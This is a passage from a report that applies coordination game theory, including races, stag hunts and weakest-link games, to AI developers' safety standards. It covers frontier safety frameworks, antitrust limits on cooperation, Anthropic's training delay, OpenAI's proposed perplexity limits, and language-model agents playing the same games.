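Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company's progress stays hidden until deployment, because the company can build a lead before its rival responds. If the risk in the example is constant, a firm that could race unseen forever would earn about 4% more than by keeping pace with safety. When the risk is in the middle range, as it is here, restraint lasts only if the rival learns of the progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay.

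Armstrong and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team race with μ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn each other's capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other later. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind therefore cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and do the same, which makes cheating less profitable. So openness is more likely to help when developers have time to react.

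Much of the remaining disagreement is about *a*, the gain from being the only one to cut corners, which is large if the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, although many of the worst risks may fall first on an AI's own developers and users, which would make *a* smaller. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning would bring a decisive advantage and argues that racing is in nobody's interest.

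### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online race game in pairs for money. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

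The table gives a player's average earnings under the simplifying assumption that both players stick to one choice for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | You safe, other unsafe | You unsafe, other safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 56% |

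When the maximum risk is 10%, being unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The other two versions, with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, are stag hunts. In the 60% version, being safe is the better choice only if a player is at least 68% confident that the other will be safe too, while in the 90% version 3% confidence is enough. Yet people made unsafe choices equally often in both.

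One likely reason is that players could mix safe and unsafe choices. A single unsafe choice is enough to beat someone who plays safe in all nine rounds. Its risk is only 10% even in the most dangerous version, and it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. A standard can therefore look like a stag hunt when developers must either follow it or ignore it, but stop being one when they can quietly skip a single test.

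Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after the other player had done so. The evidence that falling behind also made them less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned their two most detailed analyses in advance, and the estimated effect of being ahead after two safe choices was statistically significant in only one of them.

### What developers' statements can tell us

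In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing view that AI progress may need to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. That view fits a stag hunt as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in what a lab would do if all the others had already slowed down.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company would gladly say this in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so such statements can't show which game developers are playing. The condition that others act "verifiably" is more informative, because a company that planned to cheat would not want its rivals to insist on verification.

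Different standards may also create different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, and the choice between standards as a coordination problem. In the developer model, the standards differ in *a*. A company gains little from being the only one that doesn't warn others about a newly found weakness, but it could gain a great deal from being the only one to keep training larger models during a pause. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to modest standards than to a halt in development.

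### How developers differ from laboratory players

Developers have different payoffs, unlike the players in most of the experiments, and one developer with different payoffs can be enough to prevent common adoption. Suppose four developers have *a* = 3 and a fifth, which is behind and desperate to catch up, has *a* = 9. The fifth will not adopt, and if the benefit requires all five, the others, knowing this, won't either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) likewise finds that differences in developers' connections and influence affect a race's outcome.

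The effect of a clear leader is harder to predict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is, because it can do so without losing its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wide gap makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival, because waiting would mean giving up a more valuable lead.

Laboratory players are also told their payoffs, whereas developers disagree about theirs. In Han and colleagues' short race with *v* = 1.5, developers can reason correctly and still see different games because they estimate the risk differently. A developer who puts the risk at 30% thinks everyone should hurry, one who puts it at 50% sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at 80% sees a stag hunt in which safety is the natural choice.

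Even developers who agree may hold back because they doubt the others. In the five-developer model, suppose each rival has a 15% chance of being a sceptic who will never adopt the common standard. The chance that none of the four rivals is a sceptic is 52%, which is below the required 55%, so adopting isn't worthwhile even if every non-sceptic is sure to adopt. Clear public evidence of danger could reduce these doubts for everyone at once.

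Safety effort is also hard for rivals to see. After each round of a weakest-link game, players learned at least the lowest effort in the group, but a developer may know that a rival has published a policy without knowing how thoroughly it runs the tests. Askell and colleagues add that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. This makes cheating more attractive and prevents a good precedent from forming, because developers can't see what their rivals did.

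New competitors also make trust harder. With the same payoffs, the required chance for each rival rises from 86% with five developers to 89% with six and 93% with ten. An entrant may not share the incumbents' expectations, and most drops in effort in Weber's growing groups came in rounds when somebody joined. According to Just Security, a website on law and security policy, Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, so an agreement among today's leaders could soon leave out an important developer. Many models avoid this complication. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players but acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states.

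Players in the laboratory often had dozens of rounds, but a developer makes only a few major releases a year. With two developers, this probably makes a good outcome less likely, because they have fewer chances to recover from an early loss than the pairs who stayed together in the 1990 experiments. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast AI progress could make the race more like a game played only once. In a large group, however, having few rounds could help a little, since effort in large laboratory groups usually started fairly high and then fell.

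Finally, some losses may be permanent. A group of students who failed for ten rounds could try again when the bonus rose, but an industry might not get another chance after a catastrophe. In the developer model, two companies that both take permanent losses seriously could draw opposite conclusions, depending on which loss they fear. If common adoption prevents a disaster that would ruin every company, *b* is larger, and raising it from 10 to 20 lowers the required confidence in a single rival from 55% to 29%. If adopting alone could put a company out of business, *d* is larger, and raising it from 4 to 14 increases the required confidence to 76%.

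### Does anything sort developers by safety effort?

Contribution-based grouping worked because people who contributed a lot mostly shared with others who did the same. A benefit that only adopters share could help developers in a similar way. Suppose that in the five-developer model, all adopters get an extra benefit of 7 whenever at least two developers adopt. An adopter with only one fellow adopter would then earn 1 instead of losing 6. The chance of each rival adopting would have to be only about 36%, down from 86%, for adoption to be worthwhile, because a developer no longer needs everyone else to adopt.

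The benefit would have to be large and unavailable to careless developers. Government contracts could meet both conditions if agencies bought AI only from companies that followed a standard. But government customers can also penalise developers for having stricter limits. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances* reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow uses in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those restrictions are not the same as a testing standard, however.

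Membership bodies are another possibility, and Askell and colleagues compare two from other industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with the government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and punish violations in a way that membership alone did not allow.

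The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the first three use it to share information about attempts to copy their models. This information is valuable and the forum can withhold it from outsiders, so access to it could in principle reward developers for following a standard. But sharing it among members does not by itself rank them by safety effort, and nothing in these examples sorts developers as reliably as the computer sorted the students.

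### When coordination has to be tacit

Developers could remove some of their doubts by talking to one another, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1993, however, the US Supreme Court described parallel pricing, in which companies watch each other and set similar prices without agreeing to, as "not in itself unlawful". The law therefore leaves developers more room to coordinate tacitly than to talk to one another.

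On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to the alleged agreement, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable, but not to any company slowing down by itself.

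The subscribers' evidence is the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would not wait for one. In the laboratory stag hunt, announcements from both sides made players willing to take the risk. If the subscribers' argument succeeds, similar announcements could expose companies to damages.

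Fear of such cases may already limit cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, cites a joint safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025. It covered only publicly available models, and one suggested reason is that testing unreleased ones together might have raised competition concerns. That would leave out the hidden progress that matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Some cooperation still goes ahead. Bloomberg reported in April that American companies had begun sharing information about the copying of their models. Just Security, which wants a fuller joint effort, later said that fear of competition law was keeping them from working together against it.

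AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration thinks the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. The example of the colluding bidders makes this suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that every safety agreement is harmful. Although customers usually gain from price competition, they can lose when companies compete by skipping tests.

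A narrower legal permission might separate safety cooperation from collusion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the American competition agencies to create legal safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented a debate on whether existing law can distinguish such cooperation from collusion. Amodei has suggested that the government could mediate talks between labs or at least make them possible. Until the law is clearer, a developer can adopt a standard by itself, publish it and hope that others follow. This probably carries less legal risk than promising to adopt the standard if others do.

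Developers in different countries have trouble coordinating mainly because they have few good ways to communicate and no court could enforce their promises. Askell and colleagues note that differences in language and culture make it easier for developers to overlook concerns they share. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't solve this problem, since its American members have been using it to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Developers in each country can test the other's released models but see much less of what happens before release. A standard could therefore spread between them without an agreement only if it covered something outsiders can observe, such as which requests a released model refuses, rather than how carefully its developer tested it in private.

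## What developers have done so far

Outsiders can't see a developer's private tests, but they can read what it publishes about them. Since 2023 many AI companies have published a *frontier safety framework*, a document listing the dangerous abilities the company will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. If developers have been settling on a common standard by watching one another, the frameworks should show some sign of it.

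### How alike the frameworks are

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared companies' AI safety frameworks since 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve published by December 2025 and checks each for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards for released models** | 12 | None |
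| **Internal or outside oversight** | 12 | None |
| **A process for updating the framework** | 12 | None |
| **Protection of the trained model against theft** | 11 | Naver |
| **Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards** | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| **Conditions for halting a release** | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| **A schedule for tests** | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
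| **Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities** | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The average framework has 7.4 of the nine elements. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have all nine. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, has four.

These scores make the frameworks look more alike than they are. METR originally compiled its list, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had in common, so those three were almost certain to score well later. The other nine frameworks have 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%.

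The average is also the wrong figure if everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Only three elements appear in all twelve frameworks, and none of the three commits a company to stopping anything. Counting all twelve companies may be too harsh a test, since a developer is a weak link only if its models are capable enough to do serious damage, and some of these companies are far from the frontier. But xAI, which competes at the frontier, has only six of the nine elements.

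The companies mostly worry about the same dangers. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Only six cover AI that automates AI research, the danger that prompted the recent calls for a slowdown.

Several companies also set similar thresholds for biological weapons, based on whether a model could help a novice. Anthropic refers to people with a basic technical background, OpenAI to "novice" actors and G42 to somebody with only introductory experience of biology. The novice may have become a focal point because it is easy to describe and remember. However, Anthropic's threshold requires that a model can "significantly help" such people and OpenAI's that it gives them "meaningful" assistance, and neither term specifies an amount. Two companies could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether it had reached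 the threshold.

### The same element can be a different promise

METR counts what companies have written, but companies can include the same element while promising quite different things. For example, OpenAI and xAI both have capability thresholds. OpenAI writes that it does not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Magic, a company that builds coding models, calls its capability levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys its most advanced models.

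Even the firmer promises leave much unspecified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that OpenAI hardly says how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so outsiders have to judge those from the reports that OpenAI publishes with individual models.

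The wording also keeps changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more from February 2026 onwards. A rival that matched the February text would have had to follow four revisions by July to keep matching it.

The frameworks show that companies have converged on a format, but they are poor evidence that the companies take equal care. A company can weaken its tests without changing the text of its framework, or revise the text while testing as before. Players in a weakest-link game, by contrast, saw the group's minimum choice after each round.

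### Where the similarity came from

Four explanations for the convergence make different predictions about the companies that published late.

| Explanation | What latecomers should do |
|---|---|
| **Each company's own payoffs** | Publish at scattered times, keep the elements that benefit them anyway and leave out the expensive ones |
| **Imitation of the first framework** | Copy Anthropic's structure and its later changes, whether or not they have promised anybody to |
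| **Open talks** | Publish around an agreed date, with the agreed content |
| **Law** | Publish when a law takes effect, and cover the risks it lists |

The timing of the frameworks fits open talks best. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Three companies already had frameworks before Seoul, and nine followed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published their first versions in the first half of that February. Companies that were only following their own interests, or copying a document from 2023, are unlikely to have chosen the same two weeks. All twelve companies in METR's comparison had also signed the Seoul commitments.

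In December 2025, a year and a half after Seoul, eight of the twenty signatories still had no full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published none, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

Some companies that published frameworks left out parts of what they had promised. The signatories had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By METR's count, only six of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting both development and release, and Cohere's has conditions for neither. The talks therefore explain the timing of the frameworks better than their contents.

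Each company's own payoffs may explain some of the omissions. Eleven of the twelve companies promise to protect their trained models against theft, which also protects their most valuable property. Halting development is potentially the most expensive promise on the list, and four companies leave it out. But Meta, Microsoft and G42 made all of the expensive promises, perhaps because promising to halt development costs a company nothing until the promise applies.

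The strongest evidence for imitation comes from the months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the summit, though no law or agreed deadline required it. Anthropic meant other developers to copy its policy, and writes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that careful companies lead others to become more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is closer to a change in payoffs than to tacit coordination, because the recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, and a rival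 that ignores them loses staff. As with contribution-based grouping in the laboratory, though on a small scale, the reward goes mainly to those who make the effort. However, Amodei describes the effect in general terms, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company's strategy works.

The early frameworks could also be alike because they had a common source. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, before Anthropic published one, and all three companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July of that year. Imitation would be clearer if rivals had adopted a feature that Anthropic invented and that no adviser or government had suggested.

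Legal requirements came too late to explain why the first companies published their frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, when most of the twelve frameworks already existed. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Companies can prepare for a law before it takes effect, but none of these measures was close in 2023, when the first frameworks appeared.

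More recent company documents do show the influence of law. OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for "specific regulatory obligations", adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the European code requires developers to assess. The regulatory purpose can explain these additions, whereas a difference between companies can't, since OpenAI wrote both frameworks.

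METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) has since made it even easier for companies to publish similar frameworks. It is a template that anybody may copy, based mainly on the European code and partly on METR's comparison of existing frameworks. A company that publishes its first framework in 2027 may therefore be obeying a law, filling in a template or both, so its framework will be weak evidence of whether developers can coordinate tacitly.

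California's law could make developers more likely to follow their own frameworks. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that ignores its own document risks breaking the law. But the law lets each company define its own thresholds, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Players in the weakest-link game tend to lower their effort when another player does, and some AI developers have said publicly that they might lower their safety standards if another developer does.

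In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

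The other two leading developers had already written something similar. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. So within about seven months, the three companies whose frameworks METR used as its model had also converged on letting their safeguards depend on what rivals did.

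The payoffs from the 1990 weakest-link experiment can illustrate the value of OpenAI's last condition. Suppose five developers all choose effort 6, and then one drops to 2. Each of the other four earns 40 cents. A developer that also dropped to 2 would earn 80 cents, and one that dropped to 3 would earn 70. By staying slightly above the careless rival, a developer therefore gets most of what it would gain by matching the rival. This rule also stops the decline as long as nobody goes below 2, whereas in the real experiments the lowest effort often kept falling.

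This works only if developers can measure one another's safeguards. Suppose two companies have the same clause, and each thinks its own safeguards are better than the other's. If the first relaxes its safeguards a little, the second may conclude that they are no longer comparable and relax its own, which gives the first another reason to go further. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts before relaxing its safeguards makes such a spiral less likely, but OpenAI would do the checking itself.

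The condition about overall risk depends on whether safety is a weakest-link problem. If a rival has already released a model that helps novices make weapons, a second such model may add little danger, because anyone who wants that help can get it from the first. But if each unsafe model reaches new users or fails in its own way, the second release adds almost as much danger as the first. A company that has just lost customers to a careless rival would have a commercial incentive to favor the weakest-link view.

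A conditional promise can also discourage developers from being the first to cut corners, since they gain less if they expect others to relax their safeguards in response. But if one developer does cut corners, the public may end up with several careless developers instead of one.

In its new Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, Anthropic separated the protections it will keep whatever its competitors do from the measures it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic commits, for example, to maintaining at least its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations for the industry include giving a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic had presented some of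 these recommendations as its own commitments in the earlier policy, but now promises only to "strive to advance" them.

Anthropic may have behaved like a player who starts with a high choice, sees that others haven't followed and lowers it. Anthropic (2026) instead presents the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make the company's decisions more transparent. Both accounts could be true, and we can't tell from the text how much weight the company gave to each reason. But the resulting policy has the structure of conditional play, with a fixed minimum and a higher level that the company will aim for if others do.

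A fixed minimum helps rivals because it limits how badly they can be let down. But one developer's minimum does not protect the industry unless the others set one too.

### A delay that did not wait for rivals

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the decision.

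*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are also moving to safety work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that steps like this make the announcement more than a delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

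Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the world. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is a little too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement.

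Both could be right, since one is describing the company's position in the race and the other is describing when the danger arrives. If so, the delay resembles adopting a standard alone in a stag hunt. It puts the company at a disadvantage, and most of the benefit would come only if its rivals slowed down too.

The waiting period could matter more. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement in the models. Lifland's estimates are all medians of very wide distributions.

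Critics think the steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new offer to slowing to 85. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. It expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead.

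Anthropic's delay is the closest developers have come to coordination without communication. Anthropic acted first, accepted some disadvantage, and didn't make the delay conditional on what others did. If a rival postponed its own training after seeing this, the two would have matched their choices much as laboratory players do. The experiments on leadership aren't encouraging, though, since most weakest-link groups fell to the lowest choice even after watching a leader choose first.

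A training run is also harder to see than an effort level on a screen in a laboratory game, so rivals have to take Anthropic's word for when the run would otherwise have started. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could in principle check such claims.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A pause can only encourage rivals who know about it, so the value of this one as an example depends on what they knew in September.

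### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI had already proposed that the leading companies jointly limit themselves. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

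OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief reports that loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki proposes that each company promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a particular milestone.

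Perplexity has some of the qualities of a focal point. It is a single number that the companies can already measure, so nobody would have to invent a new test. Pachocki also gave something up by proposing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by being rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's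 internal index of capability.

OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, so most of the progress between them must have come from other sources. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anybody can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best such models (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. In practice it would probably slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more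 effort into everything else.

Kaplan worries about this shift as well as the lost time, because a company at its limit would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. The race experiment with safe and unsafe steps had a similar weakness, since players could gain a lot from one unsafe step among many safe ones. If a standard covers only one way to get ahead, developers can still compete in the others.

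Each company also measures its models' loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. A shared limit of, say, 0.70 could be strict for one company and easy for another. Mowshowitz doesn't mind this at first, because a company's figures can still be compared with its own earlier ones. But a rival that wants reassurance needs to know whether the limit actually restricts anyone. The Rupture Brief adds that OpenAI's two essays name no outsider who would verify the scores, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators inside the companies.

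These companies have publicly proposed limits, explained them and objected to them, which players in the experiments without messages could not do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents its ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that he hopes the field can agree on common limits.

Six of the companies also met in person in September, when they signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Altman sees the discussion of perplexity as a way to carry out the accord. Washington was considering whether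 to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The companies have so far avoided a binding agreement with each other, which competition law makes risky. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually. These commitments would be announcements like those that helped pairs coordinate in the stag hunt but often failed to keep larger groups coordinated.

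Developers have had one quick success. OpenAI published figures that could help its competitors, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same. Kaplan did so twelve days after OpenAI's essay, describing this as "responding in kind". But publishing a curve requires less sacrifice than leaving a finished model unused, and each company could see at once whether the other had done it. With a limit on capability, companies would have to give up more and could not immediately see whether others had complied. On 7 December Pachocki was still arguing that the companies "must establish a stopping point".

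## Language-model agents in the same games

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions. Such agents already shop, negotiate and write software for different people and companies, and they may need to follow common rules with agents they have never met. Researchers have begun to test them in the same laboratory games that people play. Groups of ten agents usually chose high effort in a weakest-link game, where large groups of people tend to fail. That seems hard to reconcile with another result, in which groups of four different models never coordinated in a stag hunt that required less trust.

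### Ten players and the weakest link

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anybody can download, in six games. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each of the five rounds of the weakest-link game, ten players chose an effort from 0 to 10. Each earned twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each model, so the ten players in a game were presumably copies of one model.

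In the weakest-link game, a unit of effort costs half of what it can earn, as in the 1990 experiment. The models came within 20% of the best outcome in 64% of cases, which made this game the easiest of the six for them. They came that close in only 0.5% of cases in a game about taking tokens from a shared pool, and in 2.4% in a public-goods game. In both of those games a player always earns more by being selfish, whereas in the weakest-link game the best outcome is an equilibrium.

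The 64% probably overstates how well the groups coordinated, because Kumar and colleagues' main measure for this game is average effort, not the lowest effort. If nine players chose 10 and one chose 0, the average would be 9, but each of the nine would lose 10 points.

Some small models also picked large numbers in every game. Three of them chose efforts of 9.9 or more on average, but they took nearly as many tokens as they could from the shared pool, where taking none was best for the group. High effort from a model that picks 10 in every game isn't evidence that it trusts the other players. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 adapted more to each game, with average efforts between 6.1 and 9.5.

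Kumar and colleagues ran the weakest-link game with 6 to 20 players and found no credible effect of group size. That estimate pools all six games, so it could miss an effect in the weakest-link game. Their software had an optional stage in which agents discussed strategy before choosing. They don't list it among their experimental conditions, so the agents probably played without communicating, but they don't state this directly.

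### A stag hunt that mixed groups failed

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four picked stag, each earned 10 per round. Otherwise, those who picked hare earned 3 and those who picked stag earned nothing. The cooperation rate was 0% when the agents were four different models (Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) and 52.2% when they were two pairs, with the models in each pair from the same family.

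In another version, every agent could announce one word before choosing. The cooperation rate rose to 96.7% with four different models and 100% with two pairs. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag". The agents could evidently work out which outcome was best for all of them. Without messages, they apparently lacked a good enough reason to expect the others to aim for it, which is also the usual problem for people.

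### Why the results differ

A third experiment helps explain the contrast. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played a stag hunt for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. Stag yielded 20 if all ten chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always yielded 12. The copies reached the better equilibrium, where all choose stag, almost regardless of how much they could see of one another's past choices.

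The table compares the experiments. The third column shows how likely each of the other players must be to make the efficient choice for that choice to have the higher expected payoff, if they choose independently. For the weakest-link game, this probability is calculated as if everyone chooses either 10 or 0.

| Experiment | Group | Required chance for each other player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
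| **Kumar and colleagues, weakest link** | Ten players, presumably copies | 93% | Within 20% of the best outcome in 64% of cases |
| **Ilami and Heydari, stag hunt** | Ten copies | 94% | Better equilibrium in nearly all conditions |
| **Madmoun and Lahlou, stag hunt** | Two same-family pairs | 67% | 52.2% cooperation |
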